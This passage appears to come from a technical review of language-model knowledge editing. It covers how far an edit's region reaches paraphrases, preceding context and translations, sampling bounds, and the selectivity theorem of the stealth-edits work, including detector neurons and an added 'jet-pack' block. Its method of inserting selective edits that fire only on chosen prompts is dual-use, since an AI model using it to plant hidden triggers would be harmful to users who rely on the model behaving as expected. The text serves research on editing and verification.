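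| Regions | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical: regions verified | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes extending 0.005 each way | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cubes extending 0.05 each way | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

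The small cubes have by far the most proofs, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 new medical sentences. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10<sup>30</sup>. The classifier must then give the same label throughout the larger cube, and a single point across its decision boundary makes the proof impossible. The verifier's bounds also become looser as the cube grows.

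Boxes around variants do better because their shape follows the way sentences vary. Suppose three phrasings of a question have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and an unrelated sentence has the vector (2, 0). The square that contains all three phrasings also contains the unrelated sentence. A thin box along the diagonal contains the phrasings but not the unrelated sentence, so Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes. Their medical boxes had about 200 times the volume of the wider cubes, yet the verifier proved ten times as many boxes as cubes. Marabou, a more precise verifier, narrowed the difference, proving 61.6% of the medical boxes and 38.0% of the cubes. For the robot questions, it proved 11.7% of the boxes and 1.8% of the cubes.

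Training the classifier with the proof in mind raised the share of verified boxes further, to 45.1% for robot questions and 82.2% for medical queries. During this training, the researchers searched each region for the point where the classifier did worst and corrected it there. Coverage stayed the same because the encoder did not change.

### How new the new sentences were

These coverage figures are probably too high for real users. Most of the new sentences came from simple rules that add a typo (as in "Are yovu a robot?"), drop or repeat a word, or change the word order. The same kinds of rules produced the variants that shaped the robot boxes. The table also counts sentences inside any region, whether or not the verifier could prove anything about that region.

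In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues counted only sentences inside verified boxes and added rewordings by Vicuna, an open chatbot. For their best classifier, verified boxes contained 70.6% of the medical sentences and 21.7% of the robot questions. The experiment provides little evidence about wordings that nobody used to build a box, because the test sentences and the boxes came from the same rewording procedure, applied to the same originals. A box drawn around a set of sentences contains all of them, so if the two sets were identical, the share of sentences covered would follow the share of boxes verified. The two shares were indeed almost equal, at 70.6% of sentences and 73.5% of boxes for medical queries, and 21.7% of sentences and 21.9% of boxes for robot questions.

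Few sentences of the wrong class fell inside the boxes, and none fell inside the medical ones. Embedding error was at most 0.09% (3 of 3,400 boxes), and those three boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 altered sentences from the other class. One was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which differs by one word from a question about robots.

### Rewordings in a language model

Sentence encoders are a favourable case because their training places sentences with similar meanings close together, whereas a language model's key vectors are not trained for that purpose. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) tried to learn suitable regions inside models with seven to eight billion parameters.

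For each edit, their editor, ALOE, adds a stored vector, scaled by a gate between 0 and 1, to one layer's output. The gate is exactly zero when the activation's direction is too far from a learned "address", so each edit acts only inside a cone. ALOE learns the addresses from paraphrases, which should open the gate, and from questions about other properties of the same subject, which should not.

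After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured the gates on 256 cases. The gates averaged 0.860 on the original prompts and 0.057 on rewordings. Since no gate can be negative, that average means the gates were at least half open on at most 11% of the rewordings. Across three models and three datasets, the edited models gave exactly the new answer to 22 to 47% of rewordings and at least 95% of original prompts.

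The scoring function behind the addresses did much better when tested on its own. With new subjects, 99% of queries passed the threshold for the right edit, compared with 18% when Li and colleagues used the raw activations. The finished editor differs because it adjusts its addresses to the activations that arise during text generation, then sets each threshold high enough to exclude unwanted prompts. This last step raised the score for leaving other prompts alone by 96.5 percentage points and slightly lowered the score on rewordings. A threshold cannot bring in a paraphrase whose activation points in the wrong direction. Coverage measured while designing a region can therefore differ greatly from coverage in the finished model.

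### Text before the prompt

Text before a subject's name can change the subject key, because the causal mask only blocks the influence of text after the name. In a conversation, this earlier text may be long and closely related to the fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark that tests the effect of such text by adding a sentence of at most 20 words before each of 21,782 CounterFact prompts.

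Some of the sentences name the subject, the old answer or the new answer. Others contain a word linked to one of these in Wikidata. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, a sentence that names the old answer might be about Jordan playing basketball in high school, and one with a word linked to the old answer might be about FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit succeeds only if the next 50 tokens include the new answer and not the old one.

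The table shows success rates on Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits with MEMIT and with CoRE, the researchers' own editor.

| Text before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Related to the subject | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
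| Related to the new answer | 88.0% | 93.2% |

The topic of the added sentence matters more than its presence. In a separate test of only the next ten tokens, MEMIT succeeded in 92 to 95% of cases after random sentences and in 87 to 90% after related ones. The drop was larger when the sentence came from the user in a chat. MEMIT then succeeded in 73.9% of cases after a sentence related to the old answer, compared with 86.5% after the same sentence outside the chat format.

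These success rates don't measure how many prompts fall inside the ball. When an edit fails, the added sentence may have moved the subject key out of the edit's reach, or the key may have stayed close while later layers took the old answer from the added sentence. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the drop, because Park and colleagues found that the model's attention to the related words was unusually strong when it produced its answer. An activation guarantee that holds the other token positions fixed would not cover such a prompt, even if its key were at the centre of the ball.

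CoRE changes MEMIT in two ways. MEMIT averages its keys and fits its values over prefixes that begin with common words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE builds its prefixes from the subject, the old answer and the new answer, so the fitted value has to work after distracting text. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\rVert^2$$

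Here *h<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>* is the hidden state at layer ℓ after prefix *i*, *L* is the number of layers included, *D* is the size of each hidden state, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages values that make the model's internal state depend heavily on the prefix. MEMIT edits moved the states for different prefixes farther apart, and the penalty greatly reduced this spread.

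When the prompt followed text related to the old answer, the new prefixes raised success from 72.7% to 80.1%, and the penalty added another three points. When the text named the old answer, the penalty contributed more than the prefixes. CoRE leaves the layers before the edit unchanged, so it cannot bring the keys closer together, but it can move the centre of a region by averaging different keys and can find a value that works in more contexts.

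Edits can also fail when preceding text is missing. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines edits that teach a model a whole passage. The model learns each fact together with the sentences before it, so it often fails to recall the fact when a question comes without them. Adding those sentences back almost restores the probability of the right answer.

### Translation

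A translated prompt states the same fact in different tokens, so it is a harder test than a reworded one. Verma and colleagues computed the propagation scalar α, the share of an edit that another key receives, for English ROME edits in Llama 3.1 8B. German keys received the most, with an average share of about 0.4 near layer 12. Hindi and Urdu keys received less than 0.08 at every layer. At layer 20, where the researchers made the edits, the averages were 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu.

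There is a limit to how fast the share can fall with distance, so these figures put a lower limit on how far apart the keys are. In a ball where every key is guaranteed at least 80% of the edit, the share drops by at most 0.2 between the centre and the edge. For German, the share drops by 0.79 on average, so the average German key must be at least 3.9 times the ball's radius from the centre. For Hindi and Urdu, the average key must be at least 4.9 times the radius from the centre.

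An edit made directly in the other language would add its own change *r*<sub>2</sub> to the layer's output, which may differ from *r*<sub>1</sub>, the English edit's change. Verma and colleagues split *r*<sub>2</sub> into a multiple γ of *r*<sub>1</sub> and a part *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>⊥</sup> perpendicular to it. The error that remains after the English edit is then

$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

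The key affects only the first term, through α. The second term is a mismatch between values.

For example, let *r*<sub>1</sub> = (10, 0) and *r*<sub>2</sub> = (5, 9), so that γ = 0.5. If the other key receives 20% of the edit, the remaining error is (3, 9), which has length 9.5. At 50%, the error is (0, 9), with length 9. A key that coincides with the edited one receives 100%, which leaves an error of (−5, 9), with length 10.3, a larger error than at 20%.

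Verma and colleagues produced something similar in an experiment. They trained layers 16 to 25 to give the same fact similar hidden states in different languages, then repeated the English edits. The values in the table's error column come from applying the formula to the reported averages, and the last column shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

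| Language | Share of the edit received | Squared error relative to *r*<sub>1</sub> | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 1.03 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.81 → 0.97 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

The keys moved much closer together, but the error barely fell for German and rose for the other languages. Choosing the best layer for each fact did not remove the value mismatch either. In a test on 82 facts, the perpendicular part was still 77 to 80% as long as *r*<sub>1</sub>.

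However, the error predicts behaviour only roughly. For Urdu it rose while the edits worked more often, and across layers 12 to 24 it had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with how much worse the English edit did than a direct one. One reason may be that gradient descent finds one of many values that produce the right answer, so a value can differ greatly from *r*<sub>2</sub> and still work. The success rates are also hard to interpret, because these ROME edits worked in only 50.8% of cases even in English.

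Value mismatch also occurs within one language. For 21 facts, the researchers compared an edit with one made directly on an English paraphrase. The perpendicular part was 0.72 times as long as *r*<sub>1</sub> for the paraphrase, 0.83 times for German and 1.03 times for Chinese. The ratio was also 0.83 when they reversed the statement, for example from "The capital of X is Y" to "Y is the capital of X". So even for an English paraphrase, an activation's closeness to the edited key does not show that the stored value is right.

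### What a sample of prompts can prove

A sample can give a rigorous limit on how many prompts a region misses. Suppose someone fixes a region, draws *n* paraphrases independently from some source, and finds that all of them fall inside. If the source's true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

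because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is below this value. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 paraphrases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of 300 paraphrases falls outside, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit still holds if the centre of a ball is fixed in advance and its radius is then set to the distance of the farthest paraphrase in the sample. The ball misses more than a share *p* of the source only if all *n* paraphrases came from the nearest 1 − *p* of it, which again has probability at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This reasoning fails if the same paraphrases were also used to train the space in which the distances are measured, as they are in PENME.

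Fitting a box to the sample gives a much weaker guarantee. A new paraphrase falls outside a box fitted to *n* others only if its value in some coordinate is higher or lower than all of theirs. Among *n* + 1 paraphrases in *d* dimensions, at most 2*d* can have such a value, so the probability of a miss is at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1). For 300 paraphrases in 30 dimensions, that is about 20%. Casadio and colleagues fitted each robot box to seven sentences, so the formula gives no useful limit for their boxes. For a GPT-2 XL key, which has 6,400 coordinates, it gives none until the sample reaches 12,800 paraphrases.

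Paraphrases written by a chatbot can easily fail to be independent. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna for five rewordings at a time, and the five in one reply tend to resemble each other. Sixty such replies contain 300 sentences but only 60 independent draws, which on their own support a limit of about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent draws would support.

The sentences must also be real paraphrases. Two people checked 100 of Vicuna's rewordings and judged that 70 to 88% kept the original label, depending on the annotator and the dataset. If a sample contains sentences that should not get the edit and the whole sample falls inside the region, the region includes some sentences it should exclude.

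Above all, the limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the sample. Suppose that 300 English paraphrases all fall inside a region, but 10% of users' prompts are in Hindi and all of those fall outside it. The miss rate for English is then probably below 1%, while the miss rate for all users is at least 10%. The same problem arises if the sample contains isolated questions but users ask theirs mid-conversation. The limit also does not apply to someone who searches for a wording that falls outside the region, because that person does not draw prompts at random.

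## How often do unrelated prompts fall inside?

A limit based on sampled prompts covers only one region, so every new edit needs its own test. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how often unrelated prompts fall inside an edit's region. This limit holds for every possible edit at a given layer because it depends on a property of the model, how often two random prompts have activations close to each other. An editor can estimate this before making any edits.

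### A neuron that recognises one prompt

Their method corrects a wrong answer to a single prompt by rewriting one neuron in a feed-forward block. The neuron's row in the first matrix detects the prompt, and its column in the second matrix supplies the correction. The feature map φ therefore ends at the input to the first matrix, at the prompt's last token. That input has just passed through a normalisation step, so undoing the step's fixed scaling puts every activation on a sphere of radius 1.

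Let τ be the stored activation of the edited prompt. For another activation *z*, the detector neuron computes

$$\alpha\,(z\cdot\tau - 1 + \theta)$$

where θ sets the size of the region and α the strength of the response. The result is positive when *z*·τ is greater than 1 − θ. Both vectors have length 1, so, as in HoReN, this test of the cosine is also a test of distance:

$$\lVert z-\tau\rVert < \sqrt{2\theta}$$

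The neuron tests which side of a flat boundary *z* is on. The boundary cuts a small cap off the sphere, and the cap contains exactly the points on the sphere within a fixed distance of τ. Sutton and colleagues therefore regard GRACE's distance test as a variant of their detector.

They set θ to 0.005 and α to 10,000, which gives the cap a radius of 0.1, or about 5.7 degrees. The detector's value is 50 at the edited prompt and −50 at a cosine of 0.99, which is outside the cap. The activation function turns large negative values into practically zero. Inside the cap, the detector's value falls towards the edge and is 25 at a cosine of 0.9975, so a prompt there gets roughly half the correction.

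Subtracting 1 − θ is essential. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on writing new units into transformers, found that an installed unit without a threshold responds partially wherever its key is even weakly present. Adding a threshold lowered the unit's mean activation away from its key from 0.12 to −0.031 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.004 in another.

Llama and Mamba have no bias term to store this threshold. Sutton and colleagues instead use a direction along which activations are nearly constant, so the cap's size varies from prompt to prompt. If a prompt's component along that direction is 1% smaller than the edited prompt's, the cosine threshold drops from 0.995 to about 0.985, and the cap's radius grows from 0.1 to 0.17.

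### Measuring how spread out the activations are

The theorem uses a measure called intrinsic dimension, which Sutton, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (2023). Draw two points *x* and *y* independently from the same source. A plane through *y*, perpendicular to the line from the origin to *y*, separates them if *x* lies on the origin's side. The separation fails when (*x* − *y*)·*y* ≥ 0. The intrinsic dimension *n* is defined by

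$$P\big((x-y)\cdot y \ge 0\big) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

For points spread evenly between −1 and 1 on a line, the separation fails when *x* is on the same side of zero as *y* and farther out. This happens a quarter of the time, so the intrinsic dimension *n* is 1. For points spread evenly through a disc, the chance of failure is one eighth, so *n* = 2. In general, an evenly filled ball in *d* dimensions has intrinsic dimension *d*.

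Data with thousands of coordinates can have a much lower intrinsic dimension if many points lie close together. The activations that GRACE would use in layer 18 of GPT-J have 4,096 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 13.9.

On a sphere, two different points are always separable by this definition, so the theorem replaces the 0 with a slightly negative number, δ = 2θ(θ − 2). Two activations are then not separable when the angle between them is at most twice the cap's angular radius. With θ = 0.005, that limit is about 11.5 degrees, or a distance of 0.2.

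### The selectivity theorem

> Let *n* be the intrinsic dimension, at δ = 2θ(θ − 2), of the activations of prompts drawn from some source. For any stored activation τ, a random prompt from that source activates the detector with probability at most 2<sup>−(1+*n*)/2</sup>.

By definition, two random prompts have inseparable activations with probability 2<sup>−(1+*n*)</sup>. The proof shows why the theorem's limit is the square root of this probability.

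Let *q* be the probability that one random prompt falls inside the cap. Two independent prompts both fall inside with probability *q*². Any two points in the cap are at most twice its angle apart, so whenever both prompts fall inside, they form an inseparable pair. Therefore

$$q^2 \le 2^{-(1+n)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q \le 2^{-(1+n)/2}$$

The same reasoning works for a ball of unnormalised activations. Two activations in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so the chance that a random activation falls inside is at most the square root of the chance that two random activations are within 2ρ of each other.

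| Intrinsic dimension | Chance that two random prompts are inseparable | Most false entries per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 50% | 707,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 22,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 691 |
| 40 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 0.7 |

The upper limit on the share of unrelated prompts that fall inside the set halves each time the intrinsic dimension *n* increases by 2. At *n* = 20, the limit is about 7 in 10,000 prompts. At *n* = −1, all activations are inseparable and the theorem gives no information.

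The theorem takes a square root because its limit has to hold even for an edit in the worst possible place. Suppose 0.1% of prompts belong to a tight cluster, and all other prompts are far from it and from each other. The chance that two random prompts both land in the cluster is one in a million, so the limit is the square root of that, 0.1%. An edit inside the cluster catches exactly that share of prompts. If the prompts instead form 1,000 equal clusters, the chance that two random prompts share a cluster is 1 in 1,000. The limit rises to 3.2%, although an edit in any one cluster still catches only 0.1% of prompts.

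The theorem is exact, but *n* has to be estimated from a sample. Sutton and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia passages, which form about 200 million pairs. At *n* = 20, roughly 95 of those pairs would be inseparable, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. At *n* = 39, where the limit reaches one in a million, a sample would need about 1.5 million passages to be likely to contain even one inseparable pair.

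### Editing one prompt at a time

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which replaces attention with a different mechanism. They took 1,000 prompts from CounterFact and 1,000 from ZsRE that each model had answered incorrectly. They made one edit at a time and counted how many other prompts activated the detector, repeating the tests at every fourth layer.

In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt from the same dataset fell inside the set. The researchers also tested 1,000 CounterFact detectors on a varied collection of web pages, code and other text. There were no false entries among 9,710 prompts at layer 21 of Llama or among 8,640 at layer 18 of GPT-J. In Mamba, the average rate of false entries at layer 33 was 0.016%.

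Edits worked less well in early layers, where intrinsic dimension was also lower. This is probably because the model has not yet mixed much of the earlier text into the last token's activation, so prompts that end in the same word have similar activations. Intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through each model, where edits also worked best. In early layers, it was also harder to find a correction that led the remaining layers to the right answer.

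The limit is very sensitive to the size of the cap. With θ = 0.005, which gives a radius of 0.1, it was close to zero in the middle and later layers. With θ = 0.05, which gives a radius of 0.32, it was around 10% or more in most layers of most models.

Rewriting a neuron also removes whatever that neuron did before, so a prompt outside the cap can still get a slightly different answer. To limit the damage, the method chooses the neuron with the smallest incoming weights. Sutton and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the edited and original models' perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) on text the original had written. A single edit raised perplexity by 0.07% in Llama and 0.08% in GPT-J, compared with 3.6% and 6.8% for a ROME edit. In the later layers, most of the increase came from removing the old neuron. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.9%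 to 48.4% after an edit, and by the same amount when the neuron was set to zero instead.

### Thousands of edits in an added block

For many edits, Sutton and colleagues leave the existing neurons alone and insert a new block, which they call a jet-pack. It computes

$$J(x) = x + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_1\frac{x-\mu}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert}+b\right)$$

where each row of *W*<sub>1</sub> is the detector for one edit, the matching column of *W*<sub>2</sub> is its correction, and *b* holds the thresholds. If no detector responds, ReLU outputs exactly zero and *J*(*x*) = *x*. The added block therefore preserves every prompt outside the caps exactly, as GRACE does.

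The vector μ is the average activation over 500 Wikipedia passages. Subtracting it removes a component that all activations share, which spreads them more widely over the sphere. In layer 18 of GPT-J, this raised the intrinsic dimension from 13.9 to 16.7 and so lowered the limit on false entries from 0.57% to 0.22%.

Blocks with 1,000 and 4,000 CounterFact edits had very few false entries, and detectors rarely responded to another edit's prompt. Such cross-talk was much more common in Mamba's early layers, where it could spoil the edits involved. The researchers then stored 10,000 edits in one block and tested it on the remaining 10,877 CounterFact prompts.

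| | Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | GPT-J, layer 18 | Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that worked | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Other CounterFact prompts that activated any detector | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Wikipedia passages that activated any detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theorem's limit for one edit, CounterFact | 0.18% | 0.27% | 0.48% |
| Theorem's limit for one edit, Wikipedia | 0.07% | 0.22% | 0.05% |

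The success rates include only edits for which the method had already found a working correction, so they mainly show that the edits did not interfere with each other.

The false-entry rates are for the whole block, but the theorem's limits are for a single detector. A prompt enters the block's region if it activates any of the 10,000 detectors, so its chance of entering is at most the sum of the chances for each detector. For Llama on CounterFact, the limit on this sum is 10,000 × 0.0018 = 18. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for the block. Guaranteeing a total rate below 1% this way would require an intrinsic dimension of about 39.

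A weaker guarantee still holds if the edited prompts are drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts. The square root is then unnecessary, because an edited prompt and a test prompt are a random pair. The average false-entry rate per edit is at most 2<sup>−(1+*n*)</sup>, or about 3 in a million for Llama. For 10,000 random edits, the expected total rate is at most about 3% for Llama, 7% for GPT-J and 23% for Mamba, and the measured rates were far lower.

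Testing the finished block directly gives a tighter bound than the theorem does. None of the roughly 19,500 Wikipedia passages activated any detector, so the block's false-entry rate on such text is below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence. The theorem is more useful before the block is built, when an editor is choosing a layer and does not yet know which facts will need correcting.

The total across all edits matters more than the rate for one edit because, as with PENME, unrelated prompts often trigger an edit other than the one they were meant to test. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores facts in a memory that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, so its regions are sets of phrases instead of caps. The model initially answered 17,534 CounterFact prompts about unrelated facts correctly, but later got 567 of them wrong. About 80% of those 567 prompts activated only entries for other edits,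 and 6% activated only the entry for the edit they were meant to test.

### Later bounds from the same group

In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use detector neurons to mark an image model so that its owner can identify it. They prove two further bounds on false entries.

The first applies when the detector's direction is chosen at random. For activations with *d* coordinates, mean μ and total variance *v*, the chance that the response exceeds a threshold *t* is at most about

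$$\frac{v}{d\,(t-\lVert\mu\rVert)^2}$$

With 4,096 coordinates, a total variance of 1, a mean of zero and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is about 0.1%. It works because a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to most activations. A detector for correcting a fact can't use this bound, because its direction must be the activation of a real prompt, and other prompts may well lie in that direction too.

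The second bound covers a fixed detector, including one for a corrective edit, and uses only the number of false entries in a test sample. If 2,000 test inputs produce none, it limits the false-entry rate to about 4.3%, while the older sampling bound gives 0.15% at 95% confidence. The second bound is looser because it relies on a general inequality that is not designed for rare events.

### Prompts that resemble the edit

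The selectivity theorem limits the average rate of false entries over a source of prompts, so a small group of prompts could still be affected every time. At *n* = 20, the limit is 691 false entries per million. If questions about the twin cities of other places make up 500 prompts per million, all of them could fall inside the cap without contradicting the theorem. These questions are also the most likely false entries, given the lexical bias that Rizwan and colleagues found. Other questions with the same subject key always fall inside a region around that key, however rare they are.

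An editor could apply the theorem to a narrower source, such as prompts of the form "The twin city of … is". The theorem would still hold, but activations for such similar prompts probably lie closer together, which would lower *n* and raise the limit. The source already makes a large difference for Mamba, whose limit is almost ten times as high on CounterFact as on Wikipedia.

A larger activation space does not necessarily make unrelated prompts easier to exclude. Sutton and colleagues (2023) considered points spread evenly through two balls of radius 1. In high dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the two groups almost perfectly once the centres are far enough apart. Below that distance, its accuracy falls to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) adds that the intrinsic dimension of images from one category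 stays bounded as the number of coordinates grows, because a limited number of factors determine how they vary. Prompts built from one template may behave similarly.

That paper also cautions that theorems about separating points within one dataset do not directly apply to separating two datasets. Someone who edits CounterFact facts and wants to protect ordinary conversations has to do the latter. The 2023 paper offers a suitable measure, relative intrinsic dimension, in which *y* comes from one source and *x* from another. If *y* is the edited prompt and *x* is the prompt to protect, it would describe how often a random protected prompt falls inside a random edit's set. But this is still an average, over edits as well as prompts.

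Newer editors add conditions to the similarity test. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares which parts of its memory two prompts would use, on the assumption that unrelated prompts will overlap little with any stored edit. INLAY, the editor in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), acts only if the query is similar enough to a stored edit, clearly more similar to it than to the next-best match, and about the same subject and relation. The relation check is meant to exclude questions such as one about Pittsburgh's population after an edit to its twin city. Each extra condition can only shrink the region, so any limit on false entries for the similarity test alone still holds, but coverage cannot increase.

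### A selective region can miss every paraphrase

A cap that contains only the edited prompt would have no false entries, but it would miss every paraphrase. The selectivity theorem therefore does not establish how many paraphrases a cap contains. Sutton and colleagues designed their edits to change the answer to a single prompt, and did not measure whether the edits also corrected the answers to rewordings.

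A method can let in few unrelated prompts and still cover very few paraphrases, as GRACE does. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports that on GPT2-XL, GRACE scored 3.8 out of 100 on CounterFact paraphrases, barely above the unedited model's 3.4. ROME scored 46.7 on paraphrases and only slightly lower than GRACE on unrelated prompts (95.9 compared with 98.6).

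Widening the cap to include more paraphrases quickly weakens the theorem, because its limit depends on how often two prompts have activations within twice the cap's angle of each other. HoReN's cones on Llama extend 32 degrees from the stored key. For a region that wide, the limit would be the square root of the chance that two random prompts have activations within 64 degrees of each other.
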